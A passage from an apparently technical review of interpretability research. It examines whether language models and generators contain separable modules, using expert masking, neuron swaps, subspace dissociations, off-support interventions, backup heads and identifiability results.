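| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | fail | fail |
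| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | | fail | fail |

Only Arabic passes the strict rule. Masking its family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49, which is equivalent to going from a choice among about eight equally likely tokens to a choice among 49.

### Verdicts that change with the measurement

Spanish passes the looser rule by 0.002 nats and code fails it by 0.009, so a slightly different threshold would have changed the count. The Spanish result also depends on the test text. The Spanish family was clearly selective on FLoRes-200, a collection of translated passages, but masking it also damaged performance on Arabic when the test text came from Wikipedia. The Spanish and Arabic families share two of their 16 experts, and Salomone and colleagues don't know whether the shared experts caused the damage.

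The result for mathematics depends on the measure. Mathematics passes the looser rule when the measure is the likelihood of correct solutions. But when the model had to solve problems itself, masking the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Salomone and colleagues conclude that mathematics and general reasoning share parts of the model. The samples are very small, though, and the drops amount to four of 25 mathematics problems and about nine of 80 exam questions.

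The mathematics family fails the strict rule because the damage is small relative to the width of the confidence intervals, and a larger sample might reverse the result. The failure doesn't show that this family is less selective than the Arabic one, since its ratio of side effect to damage is slightly lower (0.22 against 0.24).

For code, masking the family of experts had no effect on accuracy in 60 programming problems, but it raised the negative log-likelihood by 1.29 nats on the problem texts and 0.62 nats on mathematics texts. The experts help the model process code, but it is unclear whether the model needs them to write code, because 60 problems are too few to detect a small effect.

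The tested version of Command A+ stores each of its experts' weights in four bits, which might have blurred the differences between families. Salomone and colleagues repeated the test at 16 bits. Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict rule, with damage of 1.81 nats, and Spanish now failed the looser rule by 0.015. Rounding the weights doesn't explain the mostly negative result.

As a positive control, the researchers ran their analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In Qwen3, the sets for different languages had an overlap of 0.60 with one another and 0.19 with the sets for tasks. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. The analysis can therefore find separate groups of experts for languages and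 tasks when the router uses them. But the reported control covers only routing, so it doesn't show that the masking test would recognise a real module.

The study also had no negative control, as Salomone and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows how often a meaningless family would meet the one-third rule. They could have estimated this by building families from randomly labelled text and counting how many passed.

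Comparing raw damage also makes the rule strict, because masking any 16 experts does some general harm. If random masking did 0.3 nats of damage in every language (an invented but plausible figure), subtracting it would leave 0.33 nats for Chinese and 0.07 for English, and Chinese would easily pass the one-third test. The rule is lenient in another respect, because the table only covers side effects within the same domain (languages or abilities). It doesn't show whether masking the Arabic family harms mathematics.

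Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic is separable because it has its own script and vocabulary, but Chinese has both too and was not separable. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that the models it examined relied on shared experts for languages with plenty of training text, and more on language-specific experts for languages with little. This could explain the difference if Command A+ was trained on much more Chinese than Arabic. One success among six families is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

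### Larger and smaller groups

The families may be the wrong unit to test. Salomone and colleagues appear to identify experts by a number from 1 to 128 and to mask the same 16 numbers in all 32 layers. Each layer has its own router and its own experts, so nothing in the design connects expert 30 in one layer with expert 30 in the next. A family chosen this way could combine specialists in a few layers with unrelated experts in the rest, which would add side effects and make any module harder to detect.

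Studies of smaller groups report more specialization. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined 30 randomly chosen experts, one at a time, in three layers of OLMoE, a small open model. For each expert, the researchers wrote 20 prompts with a trigger word that should activate it and lead it to promote a certain target word. The expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. On prompts written for other experts, the router didn't select it in 80 per cent of cases. This test measures an expert's direct contribution to the output, not what the model loses without it.

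*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) removed experts chosen separately for each factual question. Removing a question's own experts made the model fail it more often than removing random ones, by over 40 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and about 30 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Removing the experts chosen for a different question was only 2 to 3 per cent more disruptive than removing random ones. This second comparison is a good test of selectivity because it controls for the possibility that the method just picks experts that are important in general.

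The opposite experiment is to keep a small group and remove the rest. Ai2, an American research institute, trained a model called EMO so that useful groups of experts would form. With only 16 of its 128 experts, chosen to suit the task, EMO performed nearly as well as with all of them. A standard model with the same architecture and training data got much worse under the same restriction. Being sufficient for a task is a stronger property than being necessary for it, and ordinary training apparently doesn't produce groups of 16 experts that are sufficient.

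### Selectivity and free combination

Selectivity does not imply modularity under the Cartesian-product definition. In the diagonal band, neither *V*₁ nor *V*₂ is a module. But if the network reads *V*₁ to perform one function and *V*₂ to perform another, *V*₁ is still perfectly selective, because setting it to zero ruins the first function and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose *V*₁ and *V*₂ combine freely, so both are exact modules. If one function depends on *V*₁ and another depends on *V*₁ + *V*₂, removing *V*₁ damages both functions, so *V*₁ fails any test of selectivity.

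The formal definition concerns which states a layer can be in, while selectivity concerns how later layers use those states. Selectivity is more useful for someone who wants to remove an ability from a model, but unlike the formal definition, it depends on a list of functions that the experimenter draws up. A component can look selective because nobody tested the other function it performs.

### Swapping the neurons that matter for a task

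Most language models built before the recent mixture-of-experts designs have no experts to mask, so researchers look for modules among neurons, the individual units inside each layer's MLP. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six such models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The domains correspond to four networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain.

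Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues gave every neuron a score:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activity shifts the model towards the right answer. A neuron whose activity falls from 2.0 to 0.5 between the prompts, with a gradient of 0.4, scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron with the same change in activity but no influence on the answer scores zero. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, or about 1,300 to 2,500 per model.

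Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. Tasks within a domain are therefore clearly related, but for sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks share a little under a quarter of the neurons that matter most for each.

The causal test checked whether the top neurons for one task also affect other tasks. For example, Han and colleagues selected the top neurons for addition, then ran the model on a multiplication problem while giving those neurons the values they had on the alternative version of that problem. If the addition neurons also matter for multiplication, the model should shift towards the wrong answer. This method resembles the hybrids made from two portraits, and they prefer it to zeroing because it keeps each neuron within its normal range. The table shows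 the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the swapped neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and by 2.5 points between domains. The evidence is strongest for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). Social and non-social neurons also did not differ significantly in how much they damaged performance on social tasks (*p* = 0.146).

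All four domains would meet the one-third rule from the Command A+ test, but only because these figures are averages over dozens of tasks, which can hide a bad side effect. Salomone and colleagues judged each family by its worst side effect. The result also depends on how many neurons the experimenter swaps. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping the top 0.1 per cent lowered accuracy by 18.3 points within domains and 2.0 between them. With the top 5 per cent, the figures were 43.0 and 16.6, so even the average side effect was more than a third of the intended one. The specialization is therefore concentrated in a small number of neurons, and larger groups that include them are much less selective.

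The size of the effect depends on the intervention too. For formal reasoning in the same model, swaps lowered accuracy within the domain by 32.9 points, while setting the neurons to their average values lowered it by only 8.0 and setting them to zero by only 6.2. A swap removes information and also gives the model evidence for a wrong answer. The contrast between domains appeared with all three methods, which makes it more credible.

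Han and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that handles the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. This is close to the negative control that the Command A+ test lacked. They found a weak division in GPT-2 between language and everything else, and no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning, so the tasks and scoring method alone don't produce the four groups.

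Tasks in the same domain may also share neurons because their prompts are similar, since physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention feelings. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity recovered the four domains much less well than grouping them by shared neurons (0.39 at best against 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). But these comparisons used only the prompts, and the neuron scores come from the last position before the answer, where some neurons may simply promote a type of answer, such as a number or an emotion word. The GPT-2 results don't rule this out, because GPT-2 rarely produces the right answer. Comparing tasks from different domains that share possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", would help test this.

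### Languages, code and school subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, reached a more negative conclusion about subjects taught in English. They tested three smaller models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of domains. One set is school subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other is English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

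They chose neurons by how active they are in each domain:

share = average activity in the domain / sum of the average activities in all four domains

A neuron with average activities of 7, 1, 1 and 1 in four domains has a share of 0.7 in the first, and a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 in each. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.6 for any school subject. For languages and code, 0.65 to 1.14 per cent of neurons had a share above 0.6, depending on the model.

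Next, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest shares in each domain, except for a few that are extremely active on all text. They subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons, a correction missing from the Command A+ test. The paper is about whether functions are separable in a model's weights. The experiments change only activity, but zeroing a neuron on every token has the same effect as deleting its outgoing weights.

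Languages and code separated cleanly. Zeroing a domain's neurons raised the negative log-likelihood of that domain's text by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats in the three models, while the average effect on the other domains was within 0.06 nats of zero. The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral-7B, at 8.58 nats, with only 0.013 nats of damage to English. Most of the damage comes from a small share of neurons, but the paper inconsistently attributes 94 per cent of the maximum damage to the top 2 per cent of neurons in one place and 72 per cent in another.

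School subjects did not separate in this way, even though a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the model's internal activity with over 85 per cent accuracy. So a network can carry information about a subject without having neurons reserved for it.

The negative result is less clear than Armstrong and colleagues suggest. They describe the damage as flat across subjects and report that, in every model, the average damage to the intended subject was at most 2.4 times the average damage to the others. But they also report that the intended damage ranged from 12.1 to 18.1 percentage points across models, and the side effects from 3.1 to 7.6. The model with side effects of 3.1 points must then have a ratio of at least 3.9, so one of these figures is wrong. If the ranges are right, the subjects in that model are selective enough, on average, to meet the one-third rule.

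The almost complete lack of overlap between the sets of neurons is also weak evidence. A neuron's four shares add up to 1, so a neuron with a high share in one domain can't have a high share in another. The sets for school subjects hardly overlapped either, with Jaccard indices below 0.017. Han and colleagues' overlaps are more informative because their scores let a neuron rank at the top for any number of tasks.

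Armstrong and colleagues attribute their results to the training data. Chinese and English texts consist of different tokens, so they change different weights during training, while biology and physics questions use mostly the same words. The researchers claim that separate sets of neurons form only where the kinds of data use different tokens. The results of Han and colleagues count against this claim, because most tasks in their four domains are in English but still depend on largely different neurons. Differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Han and colleagues used much larger models and selected neurons by their influence on the answer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues selected them by activity. Topics such as biology also differ from types of reasoning, since one biology exam may require recall, arithmetic and logic.

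All three studies found that code and mathematics rely on some of the same components, but they reached different conclusions about modules, partly because they grouped functions differently. By Armstrong and colleagues' main measure, the neurons for code are separate from those for the three languages. But zeroing the code neurons also lowered accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons did. These problems are in English, yet zeroing the neurons for English did less harm in all three models. In Command A+, masking the code experts also made the model worse at mathematics, and Salomone and colleagues counted this as evidence against a code module. Han and colleagues put code and arithmetic in the same domain because the same brain network handles both, so in their study any neurons that the two share count as evidence for a module.

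### Directions instead of neurons

A function may have a separate part of the network to itself even if no neuron does. Suppose a network stores two quantities, *a* and *b*, in two neurons:

*n*₁ = *a* + *b*

*n*₂ = *a* − *b*

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the neurons have the values 4 and 2. Later layers can recover *a* as half the sum and *b* as half the difference. If an experimenter zeroes *n*₁, the recovered values are 1 and −1, so both are wrong. But the experimenter can remove *a* alone by setting the neurons to 1 and −1, which leaves *b* = 1 intact. The two functions are separate, but they lie along diagonal directions in the space of activity, not along the neurons' axes.

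Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such directions with three kinds of linear map. The most restricted kind only sorts the neurons into groups. The second can rotate the space in any way, which is enough for the example above. The third can be any invertible linear map, so it can also stretch the space to separate directions that aren't at right angles. They train each map to put each of two functions in its own subspace, a group of directions, and leave the remaining directions as a residual.

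Their criterion comes from the study of brain injuries. A double dissociation requires that damage to one area impairs one function and spares another, and that damage to a second area does the reverse. They measure it by

index = smaller intended damage − larger side effect

with negative values set to zero. In one experiment, small recurrent networks, which update the same 256 units again and again, had to report either the movement or the colour of a stimulus. Accuracy was 87.2 per cent on both tasks. Removing the movement subspace lowered it by 36.4 points for movement and 3.6 for colour, and removing the colour subspace lowered it by 31.4 points for colour and 2.6 for movement. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Sorting neurons and rotating the space both gave values near zero for these networks, so an experimenter who stopped at either level would have concluded that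 the functions were inseparable.

In other recurrent networks, trained on 11 tasks, the result depended on the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its activity. Saha and colleagues compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one that requires picking the stronger of two stimuli. Networks with the softplus activation function had an index of at least 0.59 at every level, including single units. In networks with the tanh function, the index was 0.00 when the researchers sorted units by how much each one varied in the two tasks, 0.08 when they searched for a better sorting, 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general linear map.

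A flexible enough map might create a division that isn't in the network, so Saha and colleagues tested for this. In the movement and colour networks, the real maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts. Maps trained on shuffled answers reached 0.010. The method also found little separation between tasks that share most of their computation, with no pair scoring above 0.052.

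Saha and colleagues tried to separate syntax from meaning in language models. They trained maps on sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and with a sentence that has the same grammatical structure but different words. They then checked whether a new sentence's nearest neighbours in the syntax subspace shared its structure, and whether those in the meaning subspace shared its meaning. A score of 1 means only the intended subspace finds the matching sentences, and 0 means both find them equally well. These are the scores for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, when only the nearest neighbour counts.

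| Map | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| General linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The pattern matches the one in the recurrent networks, but the evidence is different. Saha and colleagues removed subspaces from the running recurrent networks and measured what the networks could still do. With the language models, they only compared the stored activity for different sentences. Their result shows that syntax and meaning can be read from different directions, which is closer to the evidence from the classifier that recognised school subjects than to the evidence from zeroing neurons.

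In another experiment, on the movement and colour networks, they found a single direction that predicted the strength of the movement, accounting for 77 per cent of its variance. Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks didn't depend on the information carried there.

Among the language-model experiments, only Miller and colleagues started from the principle of independent mechanisms, when they trained sparse autoencoder features to overlap less. The four studies that tested experts, neurons or subspaces for selectivity do not appeal to it. Han and colleagues and Saha and colleagues argue from neuroscience, Armstrong and colleagues from the structure of training data, and Salomone and colleagues from earlier work on causal tests of neural networks. Their results still bear on the first reading of the principle, because a component that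 can be removed without affecting other functions can change separately. For GPT-2 XL, the missing experiment is to remove the syntax and meaning subspaces one at a time while the model is writing, and check whether the removals damage only grammar and only meaning, respectively.

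## What can go wrong in the intervention itself

All of these tests change part of a running network and use the result to infer something about the unaltered network. This inference can fail even when the output really does change. The new values may put the network into an off-support state, one it never reaches without intervention, and the output then depends on how later layers handle that state. Removing a part may also leave the output unchanged because another part does the same job.

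### A unit that only the hybrid switches on

In the two-variable layer whose possible states form a diagonal band, *V*₂ − *V*₁ always lies between 0 and 0.1. Suppose the next layer contains the unit

*U* = max(0, *V*₁ − *V*₂ − 0.5)

When the generator runs normally, *V*₁ − *V*₂ is never above 0, so *U* is always 0, and someone who recorded *U* over a million images would think it never activates. In the hybrid (0.9, 0.15), the difference is 0.75 and *U* becomes 0.25. If *U* affects the picture, the hybrid shows the result of a computation that plays no part in the generator's own images.

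Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a part like *U* a hidden pathway in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Their example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if three ReLU units add up to more than zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to the example's two B states makes the network classify both as A, as intended. For one of them, though, the whole score comes from a unit that is zero for every natural input, so the network doesn't reach A the way it normally does.

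As confirmation, they move the altered state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states, and the effect disappears. This is limited confirmation because that average is the midpoint of the two natural A states, and the network doesn't assign that midpoint to class A. The same correction cancels the effect for the other B state, which had reached class A through an ordinary unit.

A hidden pathway can also cause problems later, when the context changes. Suppose an unwanted output appears when *U* + *C* exceeds 1, where *C* depends on the context, and *U* is 0 in normal running but 0.25 in the hybrid. At *C* = 0.5, the hybrid doesn't produce the output. At *C* = 0.8, the sum is 1.05 and the output appears. In normal running, it would appear only if *C* exceeded 1. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and point out that nobody can test every context to rule it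 out.

Many off-support states are harmless. If later layers ignore *V*₂, or use only its sign, an unusual positive value has the same effect as a normal one. Grant and colleagues count a departure as harmless to a claim about a computation if the computation gives the same result without it. The same departure can still undermine a claim about the computation's intermediate steps.

Interventions often put a model into states it does not reach naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates in every possible way stays within the natural states only if those states form a Cartesian product, in which case every coordinate is a module. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, for example, combining (1, 0) with (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They also tested three standard methods on Llama language models: adding average differences, replacing states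 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping along learned directions. With all three, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

The replacement value affects which hidden pathways an intervention can activate. The table shows three ways to replace *V*₂ in the ordinary state (0.9, 0.95). Its last column gives the share of all samples in which the same kind of replacement would activate *U*, assuming uniform latent variables.

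| Replacement for *V*₂ | New state | *U* | Samples with *U* active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0.9, 0) | 0.4 | 50% |
| Its average | (0.9, 0.55) | 0 | none |
| Its value in another sample | (0.9, 0.15) | 0.25 | about 10% |

All three new states are outside the band. The average does not activate *U*, but it would activate a similar unit with a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Zero is usually an arbitrary value for a component, and setting a component to zero also removes the part of its output that is the same for every input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing the component's value with its average, or with its value from another input, keeps this constant part and removes only what varies. The average may still be abnormal. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons whose joint values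 always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre of the circle, which is never one of their actual values.

A swap avoids this because the group receives values it had together in another run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice. But the combination of these values with the rest of the layer is certain to be normal only if the group is a module, which the experimenter is trying to find out.

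A conflict between the two halves can do more damage than the loss of information does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separated these effects in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For each component, they searched for the constant value that did the least damage. Neither a constant nor a value from a random other sentence carries information about the original sentence, so any extra damage from the random value must come from what it inserts.

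For the median component, substituting the best constant did 17.7 per cent as much damage as a random swap, 33.0 per cent as much as substituting the average, and 11.1 per cent as much as substituting zero. Most of the damage from a random swap therefore came from conflict. Swapping with a sentence that differed only in its names did much less damage, and the best constant did 88.9 per cent as much damage as that swap. Han and colleagues used similar matched prompts when they swapped neurons between tasks.

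Whether conflict is a problem depends on what is being tested. In a test of selectivity, it exaggerates how much a function needs the component, so matched swaps or a well-chosen constant are better. A test of the Cartesian-product definition should look for conflict, because a module's values have to fit with any values in the rest of the layer. Random swaps are right for this test because they can reveal conflict that the best constant would hide.

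### Keeping altered states close to normal ones

Grant and colleagues propose to reduce the problem by changing how researchers choose the directions to swap. The usual method, distributed alignment search, learns a linear map that splits a hidden state into parts, one for each variable in a hypothesis about the network. It trains the map so that swapping a part changes the network's answer as the hypothesis predicts. Grant and colleagues add a loss that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the intended combination of variable values.

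In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small amount of this loss brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of this loss alone cut the distance between the distributions of altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. Swaps gave the predicted answer 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent for the usual loss. Across 30 trained maps, those with smaller distances also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on (*R*² = 0.73). These maps came from three kinds of training, so the relationship may partly reflect other differences between the kinds of training.

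The remedy needs natural examples of the intended combination, and there may be none for an elephant in a china shop. The remedy also reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones, and a small remaining departure can still activate a hidden pathway, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested a related idea on a different problem, erasing one concept (such as gender) from hidden states while preserving another (such as profession). Their method moves a state only in directions in which nearby natural states vary. In 39 settings with language models, they allowed the preserved concept to lose between 1 and 10 percentage points of accuracy. A new classifier then predicted the erased concept only 0.0 to 1.6 points more accurately than always guessing the most common answer. Without the restriction on directions, that margin rose to between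 5.7 and 10.0 points, and more settings exceeded the limit on lost accuracy.

That is good evidence for staying near natural states, but some of the gain may come from the step sizes. The restricted version adapted its steps, while the unrestricted one used a single step size for every state. Avitan and colleagues also measured the results with classifiers trained on the altered states, and such a test wouldn't detect a hidden pathway later in the language model.

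### Backups that hide a cause

Mueller illustrates overdetermination with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the other rock still breaks the bottle. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Mueller reported in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination.

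The best-known case of preemption is GPT-2 small's behavior in the task with Mary and John. Three attention heads, which are components that move information between words, help write the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads made up for the loss. Removing these eight as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation on ordinary text, though the amount varied between heads.

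Backups can distort a test of selectivity in both directions. A component looks unimportant if its only function has a backup. But if a component has two functions and only one has a backup, removing it damages only the function without one, so the component looks perfectly selective. Masking experts in Command A+ might produce either error, because the router runs other experts in their place.

Looking harder at the intact model isn't enough. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and removal effect as a component that does nothing. They therefore remove the main heads first and compute

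score = effect of removing a head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

Each head's score is how much its effect grows between the two measurements, so a head whose effect grows from 0 to 0.5 scores 0.5, and one whose effect stays at 0.5 scores 0. This score ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

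Removing the main heads first requires knowing which heads those are. When two heads produce the same effect at once, neither stands out as the one to remove first. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the whole set of connections it had identified and repeated the search. It found no strong, compact backup, but the search would have missed redundancy spread thinly over many connections.

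Some apparent backups may be active all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are counterweights, which constantly oppose the main component's effect. Suppose the main component adds 5 to the right answer's score and a counterweight subtracts 2 in response. Removing the main component also removes the counterweight's response, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5. The counterweight's contribution rises from −2 to 0, which looks like a backup becoming active.

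To tell the two explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed the main signal while four language models judged statements true or false. A dormant backup should switch on only once the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. Of 81 neurons and other directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion, 52 of them as counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved as counterweights. These results don't rule out real backups elsewhere, but they change what compensation means for modules, because a counterweight is tied to the main component whenever the network runs.

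On their scale, a normal signal is +1, a neutral one is 0, and one swapped with the opposite statement's is −1. Swapping therefore changes the signal twice as much as neutralising it, which is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that swaps do more damage.

### Distances and random controls

The simplest check for off-support states is to measure how far an intervention moves the network. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between altered and unaltered hidden states in Gemma 3, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The similarity was above 0.99 for every kind of intervention. But 90 per cent of natural pairs scored between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 could be unusual. Changes are also hard to detect with this measure when natural states are so similar. The paper's better argument is that interventions at the next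 token position moved the states about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence.

Measuring distance over a whole layer can easily miss a hidden pathway. The hybrid (0.9, 0.15) is about 0.5 away from the band. If the layer also had 2,000 independent channels with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, two ordinary states would typically be about 18 apart, so the 0.5 would be hard to detect. Checking which later ReLU units become active, as Grant and colleagues suggest, would find *U* immediately, but this check misses unusual combinations of units that are each active when the model runs normally.

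They also propose a test for harm. It isolates the part of an altered state that departs from nearby natural states, adds this departure to many ordinary states and checks whether the output changes. For the hybrid, the departure is about (0.4, −0.4). Adding it to any state in the band raises *U* to between 0.2 and 0.3, so the test would flag the swap if *U* affects the output in at least one of the contexts tried.

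Random controls test whether the network is so fragile that any change of the same size would have had the same effect. The random experts in the Command A+ test matched the candidate families in number, but groups of equal size can disturb a network by very different amounts. For a stricter control, Gong and colleagues sampled 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the main heads, their method ranked the known backups no better than chance, so the original result depended on which heads they had removed.

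Replacing the chosen group of components may open a hidden pathway that replacing random groups doesn't, and a random control can't rule this out. Repeating the experiment with a different replacement value gives some protection. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, repeated its main experiments with averages in place of zeros. A result that appears with only one kind of replacement may be due more to the replacement than to the component.

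### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive checks from rules that hold in every causal model. They treat an image editor as a function *f*(*x*, *p*, *p*\*), where *x* is an image, *p* lists the current values of its causes and *p*\* lists the new ones. The rules are:

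- Composition: changing nothing leaves the image as it was, so *f*(*x*, *p*, *p*) = *x*.
- Effectiveness: the new image has the causes that the user asked for, *p*\*.
- Reversibility: changing the causes and then changing them back restores the image, so *f*(*f*(*x*, *p*, *p*\*), *p*\*, *p*) = *x*. This holds if the causal process can be inverted.

The table compares several editors on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to change the digit, and digit and colour were independent in the data. The first and last columns give average distances from the original image, so lower is better.

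| Editor | Composition error | New digit correct | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| VAE that ignores the original image | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Ordinary VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

An editor that leaves every image unchanged gets perfect scores on two of the three measures. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that one editor can be judged better than another from these scores only if it does better on all three. Improving effectiveness can also worsen composition. Monteiro and colleagues edited face portraits while keeping either all 42 groups of latent variables from the original image or only eight. Keeping only eight raised the score for producing the requested smile from 0.848 to 0.933, but it increased the composition error from 3.7 to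 20.9.

Channel swaps pass two of these tests whether or not the swapped group is a module, because overwriting a group with its own recorded values changes nothing, and putting the old values back restores the original exactly. The tests become informative only if the experimenter has to recover the internal values from the finished image. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of composition, which compares changes made one after another with the same changes made all at once. An experimenter could swap the hair in a portrait, encode the new image, swap the background, and compare the result with a portrait in which both were swapped together.

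Effectiveness is the most useful of the three for modules. In the diagonal band with clipped output, the hybrid (0.9, 0.15) fails this test because recovering the internal values from its image gives *V*₂ = 0.9 instead of the inserted 0.15. The swap had looked successful because the image was ordinary. The test can also reveal side effects if it includes the causes that should have stayed the same. It can't detect changes to anything missing from the list of causes, and because it uses only finished images, it can't show whether a correct result came through a hidden pathway.

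It also needs a way to read the causes from an image, usually a trained classifier, which may have learned the same correlations as the generator. When Monteiro and colleagues trained one on digits whose colour nearly always matched their value, its accuracy on digits fell from 99.2 to 90.7 per cent. Resampling the training images to make colour and digit independent brought it back to 96.7 per cent. Resampling works only if every combination occurs somewhere in the data, so it can't help with missing combinations, which would be the most interesting to generate.

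## Whether a network has only one correct division into modules

Even if a swap avoids all of these problems, so that the altered states are normal and no backup hides the effect, a different division of the network into parts might pass the same test. Whether one does depends on whether researchers hold fixed only the training data, the data and the trained weights, or the data, the weights and the kinds of parts they will consider.

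### Same images, different latent variables

Training data don't determine how a generator splits its work between successive layers, as the eye generator showed, or which latent variables it uses. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved the claim about latent variables in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for any generator with at least two independent, continuous latent variables. These variables can be replaced in infinitely many ways by new ones that have exactly the same distribution, even though every new variable depends on all the old ones.

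The rotation of bell curves that Gresele and colleagues described gives the idea of the proof, because it mixes the variables without changing their joint distribution. With two variables spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a rotation of 45 degrees,

old (0.5, 0.5) becomes new (0.5, 0.5)

old (0.84, 0.5) becomes new (0.76, 0.76)

Changing only the first old variable changed both new ones. Suppose a second generator takes the new variables, undoes the rotation and runs the first generator. It makes the same images with the same frequencies as the first, so a method that uses only images can't distinguish the two. If the method recovers one generator's latent variables, those variables are mixtures of the other's.

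The theorem covers generators in general, so a method could still succeed on data whose structure happens to suit it. Locatello and colleagues checked this by training more than 12,000 models with six VAE-based methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify good models without labels for the true factors. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that a generator has divided its pictures correctly.

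### Effects at right angles

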